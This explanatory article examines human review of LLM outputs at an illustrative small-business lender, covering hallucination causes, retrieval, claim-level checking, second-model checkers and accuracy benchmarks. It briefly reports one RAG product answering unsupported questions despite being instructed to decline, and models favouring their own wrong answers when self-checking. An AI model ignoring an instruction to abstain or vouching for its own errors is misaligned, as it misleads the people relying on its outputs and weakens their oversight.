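# Human Oversight of AI Outputs in Business Decisions as Factual Accuracy Improves

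## What it means for a person to oversee an AI's output

Human oversight of AI means having people monitor, check, correct or override what an automated system produces. In companies, this usually means that an employee looks at a draft from a large language model (LLM) before anyone relies on it. An LLM is an AI system trained on text that writes answers, summaries and recommendations. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that regulators, developers and consulting firms all recommend some such arrangement, but that the presence of an overseer does not make the oversight reliable. Its reliability depends largely on what the person checks, when they check it, and how often the output contains errors.

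A business decision here means any use of an output that commits a firm to something or influences the people who make such commitments. Examples include a loan approval, an answer to a customer about an early-repayment fee, and a profit figure in a board paper, even though the figure is not itself a decision. Preparing a decision can be hard to distinguish from making one. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, note that the European Union's Court of Justice has held that producing a credit score can by itself amount to an automated decision.

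The running example is an invented lender to small and medium-sized companies. Each month its LLM reads applicants' accounts and drafts 1,000 loan summaries that credit officers use when deciding whether to lend. The same LLM answers customers' questions about fees, rates and repayment dates. The lender's numbers are illustrative, but the set-up is ordinary. BMO's *Aura* (2026) describes an assistant that drafts commentary for key sections of the Canadian bank's commercial credit submissions. Underwriters used to write this commentary by hand and now review it.

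### Why a language model can state falsehoods fluently

An LLM is first trained to predict the next word across a very large body of text. This teaches it whatever recurs, such as spelling, grammar or the tone of a credit memo. A fact that appears only once, like a private person's birthday, follows no pattern and can't be worked out from the rest of the text. A sentence with the wrong date is just as grammatical as one with the right date, so fluency doesn't show that a statement is true.

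Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, turned this observation into a mathematical bound. Their proof relates generating statements to the simpler problem of sorting valid statements from invalid ones. Any LLM can do this sorting, because it assigns a probability to every statement, and those above a chosen cut-off can be classed as valid. The LLM's rate of generating errors is at least roughly twice its rate of sorting errors, which is high where the facts follow no pattern. In a simplified version of the problem, the rate of false statements is at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no mistakes.

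That result applies only to the first stage of training. Later stages lower the rate but do not eliminate the problem, partly because of how developers score models. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention, such as "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares this to a multiple-choice exam, where a wild guess might earn a mark and a blank never does. When Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots what the letters PGGB stand for, each gave a confident but wrong expansion. One expansion was the name of an investment fund, described as listed on the New York Stock Exchange.

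An applicant's debts and profit margins are one-off facts of this kind. The lender cannot expect its LLM to have learned them in training, so its software first fetches the applicant's accounts and has the model answer from those. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

### True, supported and right

Suppose a summary gives a haulage company's turnover as £4.2 million. A reviewer could ask whether the company really turned over that amount, whether the accounts give that figure, or whether the lender should make the loan. People often treat these as a single question about "accuracy", but their answers can differ.

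If the accounts are out of date or wrong, the summary can match them perfectly and still be false. A reviewer who only compares the summary with the accounts will miss the error. Such a summary is grounded, meaning that the documents given to the model support it, whether or not those documents are right. *HalluLens*, a 2025 test of LLM errors, makes the same distinction and gives time-sensitive knowledge as a case where text can be consistent with its source but untrue.

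A summary can also include a true claim that its source does not support, such as that the company lost its largest customer in March, when the accounts never mention it. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) defines the two tests, both of which treat an answer as a set of claims. Under the support test, an answer fails if the reference material does not support every claim. Under the truth test, it fails only if a claim contradicts the reference, or if a specific claim such as a date or a name is false. The tests agree about a plain correct answer, a correct answer with a false detail added, and a wrong answer, but disagree about a correct answer with a true detail added. Using 900 answers that a person had labelled for truth, Valjakka and colleagues found that automatic graders applying the support test tended to mark such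 true additions as errors.

The right test depends on the use. For general questions, the extra detail does no harm. For a loan summary, the support test is probably better because a credit officer cannot rely on a statement they cannot trace. Valjakka and colleagues themselves acknowledge that support is often the right target when a model works from supplied documents. Writers use "hallucination" for both false and unsupported statements, and they disagree about which it should mean. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) lists falsehood and departure from the source as two types of hallucination, while *HalluLens* reserves the word for inconsistency with the user's input or the training data. It is safest to say "false" or "unsupported" each time.

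Neither test shows whether the loan is a good decision. Every statement about the haulage company may be true and supported, and the loan may still be a bad one, because the summary left out a note about a pending lawsuit or because the lender already has too much money in haulage. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026) describes a prototype at the Austrian bank Erste that addresses part of this problem by extracting rules from the bank's lending policies and comparing corporate loan applications with them. It looks for policy exceptions, missing information and possible violations, any of which could occur in an application with no false sentences. Such a check is only as good as the policies, and PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) reports that banks are often letting AI score borrowers and draft loan memos without updating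 their own rules.

A reviewer sometimes has no single correct answer to check an output against. Mitchell and colleagues observe that this is often true of long-form text, and two competent credit officers can disagree about the same loan. Banks seem to use AI mostly for work that requires less of this kind of judgment. In Thomson Reuters' *Banks are using AI to review loans* (2026), Gabe Nachand of the advisory firm Baker Tilly says that banks mainly use AI for legwork such as refreshing credit scores and updating collateral values. AI typically does not decide how much a bank should set aside for loans that may go unpaid.

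The error rate, written q, is the share of AI outputs in a given task that contain at least one error that matters. It counts whole outputs rather than individual claims because people use the whole output, and the two rates can differ widely. Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, had four AI agents write 1,440 investment memos and compared 77,272 claims in them with official filings. The filings refuted only 1.17% to 1.77% of the claims, depending on the agent, but 37% to 41% of the memos contained at least one refuted claim.

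An average memo in that study held about 54 claims, so even a small chance of error in each claim adds up to a large chance of at least one error in the memo. (If the refuted claims had been spread randomly across memos of equal length, even more memos would have been affected, 47% to 62%, so either the errors cluster in some memos or the memos vary a good deal in length.) These figures only approximate q. Some of the refuted claims may have been too trivial to matter, which would make q lower, but counting refuted claims misses omissions and bad judgement, which would make it higher.

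### Five arrangements

A firm can give the person overseeing an AI more or less to do. The table lists five arrangements at the lender, from the most human involvement to the least. The last column shows what happens if the person does nothing, which is a good way to tell the arrangements apart.

| Arrangement | At the lender | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| A person decides with AI advice | An officer studies the application, consults the LLM's summary and decides | There is no decision |
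| A person approves each output | The LLM drafts a summary and a recommendation, and an officer signs it off or sends it back | The recommendation has no effect |
| A person audits a sample | Recommendations take effect, and a reviewer later examines a random 50 of the 1,000 | All 1,000 take effect, and errors go unnoticed |
| A person handles only exceptions | The LLM settles the clear cases and passes the doubtful ones to an officer | Clear cases take effect, and doubtful ones wait |
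| Nobody reviews | Customers receive the LLM's answers directly | Every answer takes effect |

In the first two rows, a human is in the loop, meaning that a person must approve or make each decision before it takes effect. Baum and Laux call this a gate and contrast it with a switch, where the process runs by default and a person can step in to stop or change it. The two can look nearly identical on a screen. Suppose the lender changes its software so that a recommendation takes effect unless an officer objects within ten minutes. The officer sees the same draft and buttons as before, but if the officer does nothing, a recommended loan is now granted instead of blocked.

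"Human in the loop" describes a person's position in the process, but doesn't specify whether they read the draft or how they form a view of it. A required signature counts as a gate even when it has become routine. Baum and Laux treat the way a person forms a view as a separate dimension, since two people in the same position may differ in whether they judge independently of the machine or rely on its output. An officer who reads the accounts before the summary can offer a second opinion. Reading only the summary is a much weaker check, because the officer can judge only whether it sounds plausible, and fluent writing reveals little about accuracy.

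In a sampling audit, someone checks a random share of outputs, which can reveal a problem in the process and lead to a repair. The audit comes too late to stop a loan already made, unless the lender holds the whole batch until the audit is over. An exception handler can stop a bad loan before the money leaves, but only if the case reaches her. This arrangement usually takes the form of selective automation, in which the AI decides the cases on which it is confident and people decide the rest, so she doesn't see the AI's confident errors. The auditor's random sample does include confident cases. It is debatable which arrangement involves people more, and a firm can use both.

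Published scales divide oversight differently, and their labels can mislead. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines five roles for the user, ending with an observer who can read activity logs and press an emergency off switch. In the role before that, the "approver", the agent contacts the user only after a failure, in a high-risk state or when an action needs consent, which is closer to the fourth row of the table than to the second. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes three arrangements. In its account, approving each decision gives the strongest control but is the slowest, and it becomes rubber-stamping when volumes are high. Reviewing only aggregate performance copes with high volumes but reveals harm to an individual late. The paper recommends layering the arrangements by stakes, with individual approval for decisions above a certain value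 or affecting vulnerable people.

Even when nobody reviews an AI's outputs, someone has usually set limits on the system beforehand. A lender might bar its chatbot from quoting an interest rate. Baum and Laux count setting such limits as a form of human control, as long as someone revisits them based on how the system behaves.

### The puzzle, and where it comes from

Suppose better retrieval and automatic checks cut the lender's q from 10% to 1%, so that flawed summaries fall from 100 a month to 10. Reviewers who catch 80% of flawed summaries used to stop 80 a month. They now stop 8 for the same 1,000 readings, which weakens the case for reading every summary. The catch rate may also drop, because a reviewer who sees 99 good summaries for every bad one may stop reading carefully. If it drops to 50%, reviewers stop only 5. Escaped errors, which reviewers miss and which reach whoever uses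 the output, still fall from 20 a month to 5, so the lender is better off than before. But the review now contributes very little, and the remaining errors are harder for people to catch.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where mistakes are expensive, states that human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets, so the cost of verifying highly accurate output can rise. Crosman (2026), in *Another potential AI problem*, reports that bank leaders are starting to worry about staff who miss mistakes by models that are usually right.

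*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this worry in chemical plants, power stations and aircraft long before LLMs. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, started from the attitude of the engineers who design automatic systems. They regard the human operator as unreliable and try to design the operator out. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the engineers cannot automate, plus the job of watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

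Citing earlier laboratory work on vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm can monitor the display instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring the operator to keep a written log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.

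Bainbridge thought another irony more serious. A firm installs a machine because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to make sure the machine is doing the job well. The operator cannot follow the computer's calculations as they happen, so he or she can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the firm automated the decision because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear how useful that judgement is as a check, and Bainbridge concluded that the monitor's task was impossible.

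Operators who only watch also lose skill, because people retain knowledge by using it. The first generation of monitors could rely on what they had learned running the plant by hand, but their successors would not have that experience. The same may be true at the lender, where officers who once wrote the summaries themselves know how a set of accounts can mislead. She concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training people. Her suggestions included a short spell of manual control in every shift or, failing that, practice on simulators. She warned against making the computer fail more often just to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. She also thought that more human involvement was not always better, and cited one study in which performance got worse with computer help because the operators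 still made the decisions and had to check the computer as well.

Mitchell and colleagues apply the argument to present-day AI agents and conclude that overseeing such systems wears down the abilities needed to oversee them. The argument applies imperfectly to office work, because Bainbridge's operators watched a continuous process and had to act within minutes or seconds, whereas a loan summary doesn't change and the officer can go back to the accounts. The half-hour limit comes from people watching displays and may not apply to reading documents. Bainbridge also remarked that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not short of time, but a credit officer who alone had to clear the lender's 1,000 summaries a month, about fifty each working day, would be short of time.

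## How retrieval and automatic checks reduce factual errors

Software can do much of the source-checking that a credit officer has no time for. Before she opens the haulage company's summary, programs can fetch the accounts, have the LLM write the summary from them, check each statement against its source, and remove or hold back any that fail.

Retrieval alone can make a large difference. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) put 1,000 short factual questions to three commercial RAG products and to an LLM with no documents. The LLM alone answered about 56% of the questions wrongly, and the RAG products 2% to 3%. The researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, which sells one of the products, although OpenAI's product scored highest on their main measure. They also made retrieval fairly easy, and easier than it usually is with a lender's files, by collecting one web page for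 each question. That page contained the answer for 982 of the 1,000 questions.

### Finding the right passage

The haulage company's file might hold three years of accounts, some bank statements and a few emails. The software first cuts these into short passages and builds an index. It can index the words, so that a search for "turnover" finds passages containing that word. It can also convert each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Passages with similar meanings have similar embeddings, so the same search also finds passages that mention "revenue". Many systems run both searches and merge the results. The LLM then receives only the few highest-ranked passages.

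Splitting documents into passages can separate a figure from whatever explains it. A table of debts may land in one passage and the note "all amounts in thousands" in another. Statutes have the same problem, because a definition or exception can sit far from the clause it modifies. Afane, Hariri and colleagues tested STARA, a tool some of them had helped build, in *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026). STARA preserves the hierarchy of a legal code and attaches definitions and cross-references to each piece. On 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law in American states, it was right 83% of the time, compared with 66% for the best standard RAG system from an earlier study. The way STARA splits the text may not explain the whole gap, since it also has an LLM judge the relevance of every provision that passes a keyword filter.

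Searching gets harder as the collection grows. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) had a small LLM check 293 claims, first against small stores of evidence that human annotators had selected, and then against full collections, including some twenty million Wikipedia passages. Accuracy was 17 to 29 percentage points lower with the full collections. Letting the LLM review its results and search again did not recover the loss. A lender can avoid some of this difficulty by searching only the applicant's own file.

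A search cannot find a document that nobody uploaded. If the file has last year's accounts but not this year's, the summary will match its sources but be out of date, and the later checks will pass it. Ranking the sources helps a little. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval* (Haque, Mehdi and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that searches trusted archives first, discards irrelevant documents, and turns to the open web only if it still lacks an adequate answer. The lender could put audited accounts ahead of emails in the same way, but it would need a separate rule about dates.

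### Writing from the passages

The LLM now receives the passages, with an instruction to answer only from them and to cite one for each statement. It may still fill a gap from what it learned in training, which for a small haulage company probably means inventing something. Models can also make up names, dates and amounts even when the retrieved text contains the correct ones, as Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) note in *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*.

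A citation does not rule out either problem. On questions that the documents could answer, Do Rosario and colleagues found that 98% of the wrong answers from CustomGPT.ai's product cited sources, and all of those from Google's product had retrieved text attached. Typically, the search had found related text that did not settle the question, and the LLM answered anyway. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026), a position paper, argues that in law a cited source must be real and must also support the particular claim for the right date and jurisdiction. In a loan summary, the link beside the borrower's turnover figure might open genuine accounts that belong to its parent company.

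A firm has to test the combination of search method and LLM it plans to use, because it is hard to predict which will work well together. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, paired two search methods with four LLMs and asked the eight resulting systems 317 legal questions. They counted an answer as flawed if the evidence contradicted or did not support at least one of its claims. On European data protection law, GPT-5 gave fewer flawed answers with word search than with embeddings (20% against 36%), while GPT-4 gave more (31% against 20%). As in the investment memos, the error rate for GPT-5 with word search was much lower per claim than per output. Only 1.5% of its claims were contradicted or unsupported, but its average answer contained about 18 claims.

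### Getting a model to abstain

If the accounts do not include the company's debts, the summary should state that. The simplest way to get a model to abstain is to include that in its instructions. Software can also force it to abstain by blocking the answer when the search returns nothing or when too few claims pass a later check. Haque and colleagues do the latter, and their pipeline returns an apology once it has exhausted its sources.

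Developers can also change how they score answers, which addresses the exam problem that Kalai and colleagues described. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses k points and an abstention scores 0. If a model is right with probability p, its expected score from answering is p − k(1 − p), which is above zero only if p is greater than k/(k + 1). With no penalty, guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the guess has any chance of being right. With a penalty of 4, the model should answer only when it is more than 80% confident. The rule works as intended only if the model's confidence is calibrated, so that answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

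Do Rosario and colleagues used this penalty to score the products, without telling them about it. They also tested abstention directly by asking each product, three times each, the 18 questions whose collected pages did not contain the answer. A product that relied only on its documents would have declined every time, but CustomGPT.ai's product answered 16.7% of the time, OpenAI's 22.2% and Google's 98.1%. An ordinary accuracy score would not have shown this difference, because in the full test all three were 97% to 98% accurate when they answered.

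Google's product gave 53 such answers, 33 of which were correct though unsupported, because the questions concerned public facts that an LLM can pick up in training. The researchers expect the same behaviour to produce made-up answers when the documents are private, though they did not test this. Eighteen questions are too few to tell CustomGPT.ai's product and OpenAI's apart, but the gap between those two and Google's is far too large to be chance. Google's product gave these answers even though it had been instructed to decline when the documents lacked an answer, an instruction that CustomGPT.ai's product did not receive.

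Abstaining can leave answerable questions unanswered. CustomGPT.ai's product declined 11.1% of all the questions, although the documents contained answers to nearly all of them, and it got 87% right overall, compared with 97% for Google's. An officer at the lender would have to look up each missing answer herself.

Questions that contain a false assumption are harder still. A customer might ask the lender's chatbot why the early-repayment fee went up in May, when it did not. The search will find passages about the fee, and the LLM may then explain an increase that never happened. Haque and colleagues tested their pipeline on 650 questions. A judging LLM usually preferred the pipeline's answers to those of an unaided LLM, but the pipeline kept accepting false premises. They suggest checking whether a question is answerable before searching. Das and colleagues also found high rates of unsupported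 claims in answers to human-written questions with false premises.

### Checking claim by claim

Suppose the draft says that turnover rose to £4.2 million, helped by a new supermarket contract. Claim-level verification splits this into separate statements: turnover was £4.2 million, it rose, the company won a supermarket contract, and the contract contributed to the rise. The software looks for evidence for each statement, and may find support for the first two in the accounts but nothing about a supermarket. A check on the whole sentence could easily miss the unsupported claims, because most of its words match the source.

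One way to check a claim that takes little computation is to measure how closely its embedding resembles those of the retrieved passages. Shen (2026), in *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested a method based on such similarities on 5,767 answers from six older LLMs. On average, supported answers scored slightly higher than unsupported ones for the Llama 2 models, but lower for GPT-4. One unsupported answer, about cleaning under a laptop keyboard, got a perfect score because its phrasing closely followed the passages. Only 4.4% of GPT-4's answers contained unsupported material, so the comparison includes few such cases, but it suggests that a fluent model's errors can closely resemble its sources.

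Jia and colleagues instead compare each name, date and amount with the retrieved text by wording, meaning and numerical value. They then alter the evidence slightly, for example by removing the best-matching passage or the punctuation, and check whether the match holds, since a coincidental match is more likely to disappear. This seems well suited to loan summaries, where a wrong digit can matter more than clumsy writing.

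An LLM can also compare a claim with the evidence and give a verdict, but this check may fail even when the LLM has the evidence it needs. When Pavlíček and colleagues used small evidence stores and a single search, their system labelled 34 claims "not enough information" although evidence existed to settle them. The LLM had all the necessary evidence in 33 of those cases. It abstained in 15, and in the other 18 it reached a definite verdict that the system's validation rules then overturned.

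One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The LLM's written reasoning interpreted the evidence correctly and concluded that the claim was false, but its verdict was "supported". A rule detected that no passage backed this verdict and replaced it with "not enough information". The rules lowered accuracy by six points on one set of real-world claims. A lender that kept only the final verdicts would not know that improving the search would not have fixed these errors.

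### Deleting, rewriting or escalating

When a claim fails an automatic check, the software can delete it, repair it or pass it to a person. Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared the automatic options on 916 answers that a detector had flagged. They split the answers into 7,926 claims, of which 3,014 went to repair because an LLM rated them less than 50% likely to be supported. One version of the software deleted these claims, a second tried to replace each one with text from the source, and a third had an LLM rewrite each one. The second and third versions deleted a claim when no acceptable repair was available.

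One claim read "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison", but the source gave only the possible prison term. Deleting the claim lost both halves, whereas rewriting it as "She could face 15 years in prison" kept the supported half.

Three other LLM judges, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, then assessed the answers. The table shows how much each treatment reduced the share of answers they judged to contain unsupported material.

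| Treatment | Qwen as judge | Llama as judge | Gemma as judge | Text kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting | 39 points | 26 points | 4 points | 64% |
| Rewriting | 28 points | 21 points | 1.5 points | 80% |

According to all three judges, deletion removed the most unsupported material, followed by replacement and then rewriting. Their estimates of the size of the gain differed enormously. Gemma flagged unsupported material in more than 94% of answers under every treatment, and in 97.7% of the original answers that human annotators had marked as clean, so its ratings could show little improvement. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than any single figure.

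An automatic repair can pass a factual check but lose the original meaning. One answer described a restaurant's ambience as classy and casual, and the software replaced this claim with a sentence from the source about the menu being "too scattered and overwhelming". The source supported the new sentence, and the researchers' measure counted it as retained text. At the lender, a similar repair could replace a doubtful statement about the company's largest customer with an accurate one about depreciation. The officer would see a summary with no apparent errors and would not know that there had been a question about the customer.

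The checker also flagged many claims that human annotators had not. It caught 86% of the claims that the annotators had marked as unsupported, but they had marked only 40% of the claims it flagged. As a result, the software edited 83.5% of the answers that the annotators considered clean. Mulakkayala and colleagues could not tell whether those edits damaged sound answers or removed errors that the annotators had missed, and they did not measure which versions readers found more useful.

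Escalation avoids some of this damage because the software leaves the sentence in place and marks it for the officer. Reviewing it takes her time, but she can see the original claim. Escalation is probably the better choice for a warning about debts or a lawsuit, since deleting a poorly supported warning can make the borrower look less risky than it is.

### A second model as checker

A lender might have a second LLM check whole drafts. Suppose 50 of its 1,000 monthly summaries (5%) are wrong. If the checker catches 80% of them and someone corrects each one, 10 remain and the error rate q falls to 1%. If the two LLMs tend to make the same mistakes and the checker catches only 40%, 30 remain and q falls to 3%.

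The checker will also flag some accurate summaries. If it wrongly flags 5% of the 950 accurate ones, that adds about 48 false alarms to the 40 correct flags in the better case. If the drafting model improves until only 10 summaries in 1,000 are wrong, and the checker stays the same, it will make 8 correct flags and about 50 false ones, so roughly six out of seven flags will be mistaken.

False alarms do more harm when software acts on them automatically. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave several checking systems the same evidence on 300 real-world claims. In one system, two LLM roles proposed quotations for and against a claim, an auditing LLM judged the quotations, and ordinary code derived a verdict or abstained. When this system reached a verdict, using it in place of a single LLM's verdict raised accuracy by 3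 to 10 points, but also overturned four to five in every hundred verdicts that had been right.

A much simpler method, asking the LLM five times and taking the majority answer, did about as well as the elaborate system. With the smallest LLM, the majority answer was right on 196 claims and the elaborate system on 195, compared with 186 for the LLM on its own. Using an auditor from another model family did not make the system's decisions more independent of the original LLM. When the researchers withheld the relevant evidence, the single LLMs and the elaborate system still gave verdicts on 7% to 14% of the claims.

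Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that helps explain why a different family may not help much. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that two LLMs wrongly accept, and let ρ be the correlation between their mistakes. The share that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two LLMs each accept 20% of false claims and their mistakes are independent, both accept the same false claim 4% of the time. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.36, this rises to 9.8%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces the rate to 8.2%, while halving one model's error rate at the original correlation reduces it to 6.3%. In this example, choosing a more accurate checker helps more than choosing one whose mistakes are less correlated with the other model's.

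Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight LLMs in pairs, with both models judging the same fixed claims. With one method of reading the models' internal states, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between them from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly. Mistakes may coincide more when one LLM instead checks text that another has written.

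They also describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The lender could ask both LLMs whether turnover rose and, separately, whether it fell. If both answer yes to both questions, each must have made a mistake. The test cannot detect an error if both confidently pick the wrong direction.

### How far different models' errors coincide

Studies using multiple-choice questions find that LLMs often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two LLMs both got a question wrong on one widely used test, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. More accurate LLMs shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question picked the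 same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of them.

Adding more checkers therefore helps less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine LLMs from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes carried only as much information as about 2.2 independent ones (9/(1 + 8 × 0.39)). Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. People often disagree about these sentences too, so some of the "errors" are debatable. Mathematics leaves less room for dispute, and Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 LLMs all failed the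 same 5.2% of problems, so no vote among them could have produced a right answer to those problems. That share is about 2.5 times what the correlations between pairs of models would predict, though it rests on only 17 problems.

These results may overstate the danger for a loan summary, because multiple-choice questions give every model the same tempting wrong answers, and a checker that has the accounts need not rely on memory. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, had LLMs decide whether long AI-written research reports met specific requirements. The best scored 94.7%, averaged over met and unmet requirements, about the same as human annotators. On records of AI agents writing software, which were about seven times as long, the best score was 89.4%.

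*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 150 errors planted in code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another company's model found 56.7%. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the other company's strongest model, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one.

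The evidence against letting a model check its own work is clearer. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), an experiment on questions about medical images, every LLM was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than other models' wrong answers, even though it could not see who had written them. When one model checks a different model's work, catch rates of 40% and 80% both seem plausible. The lender can find out which is closer by planting errors in old summaries and counting how many the checker finds.

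### Legal research tools

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2024), a preregistered Stanford study, was an early public test of RAG in commercial legal research. It tested tools from LexisNexis, which had promised "hallucination-free" legal citations, and Thomson Reuters, which had described RAG as a way to avoid hallucinations. The tools gave false answers, or answers that their cited sources did not support, on 17% to 33% of queries. They did better than GPT-4 without the legal databases, but far worse than the advertising implied.

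Later tests used different tasks, so they do not show a simple trend. Afane and colleagues tested the two companies' newer features for comparing laws across American states, using the same questions as for STARA. Westlaw AI, from Thomson Reuters, was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64%. Answering "yes" to every question would have scored 50%. Westlaw AI found 91% of the provisions that existed but also reported 596 that did not, while Lexis+ AI found only 29%. Westlaw AI limited questions to 300 characters, so the researchers had to cut most of the explanation they gave the other tools. Among the academic systems that Das and colleagues tested, the best combination still produced an unsupported or contradicted claim in 8% to 20% of answers, and the worst did so in nearly half.

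Lawyers and people representing themselves still submit court filings with such errors. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker with 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. Growing use could explain much of the rise, and the count includes errors from general chatbots as well as legal tools. But in October 2026, a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without checking them.

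The reference answers used to measure accuracy can also be wrong. Afane and colleagues graded STARA against a survey of state laws that government attorneys take more than six months to compile. When the researchers checked STARA's apparent errors against the statutes, many were provisions the attorneys had missed, and correcting for these raised its accuracy from 83% to 92%. The researchers did not make the same corrections for the commercial tools, so those tools' true scores may also be higher.

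## What factual accuracy scores show and what they leave out

Published "hallucination rates" can differ greatly between closely related models. In early September 2026, OpenAI gave a rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra and changed it to 2% the same afternoon, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). In November, Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, gave a rate of 59% for the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The two rates almost certainly count different things, and the gap does not mean that the newer model is thirty times less reliable. Neither rate is the error rate q that a lender needs for its own loan summaries.

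### What the 59% means

The 59% comes from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of what models can recall without looking anything up. It has 3,000 questions on business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. The "hallucination rate" is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined or answered only in part. So GPT-6.2 Astra gave a wrong answer 59% of the time when it failed to give the right one, which does not mean that 59% of all its answers were false.

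A more accurate model can guess more often when it lacks the answer and still be wrong less often overall. Suppose a cautious model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, gets 80 wrong and declines 320. The hallucination rate is the share of questions not answered correctly that the model got wrong instead of declining, so the cautious model's rate is 80 out of 400, or 20%. A more accurate model gets 900 right, gets 60 wrong and declines 40. Its hallucination rate is 60 out of 100, or 60%, but it is wrong on 6% of all questions, compared with 8% for the cautious model.

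A model gets h(1 − a) of all questions wrong, where h is its hallucination rate and a is the share it answers correctly. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the test, 79%. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, is 67, so it got about 12% of the questions wrong. Its hallucination rate is therefore about 57%, which is 12% divided by the 21% it did not answer correctly.

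The table gives rates from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), its October article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, and its current results. The last column is calculated from the formula. Every other model missed at least 21% of the questions, which sets a minimum for its wrong answers. The maximum is the hallucination rate itself.

| Model and effort setting | Hallucination rate | Share of all questions answered wrongly |
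|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | 59% | at least 12% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | about 57% | about 12% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, maximum | 55% | at least 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 50% | at least 10% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 11% | at most 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | 4% | at most 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 4% | at most 4% |

Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate of wrong answers among these models, but Fable 5.2 is the most knowledgeable. Fable gives wrong answers about three or more times as often as Argon because Argon usually declines when it does not know. The rate also depends on the effort setting, which controls how much computation a model spends on an answer. Carbon's rate is nearly three times as high at high effort as at medium. A model can have a low rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the next lowest rate after Argon, 8%, and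 a model that declined every question would score 0%.

Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, so by the rule in the previous section, guessing raises a model's expected score whenever it is more than 50% confident. With the 4-point penalty that Do Rosario and colleagues used, Fable 5.2's score would fall from 67 to about 31. Argon would need to get only about 41% of the questions right to beat that. A lender that would much rather look up a fee than misquote it may therefore prefer a model with a lower net score.

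### Guessing and calibration

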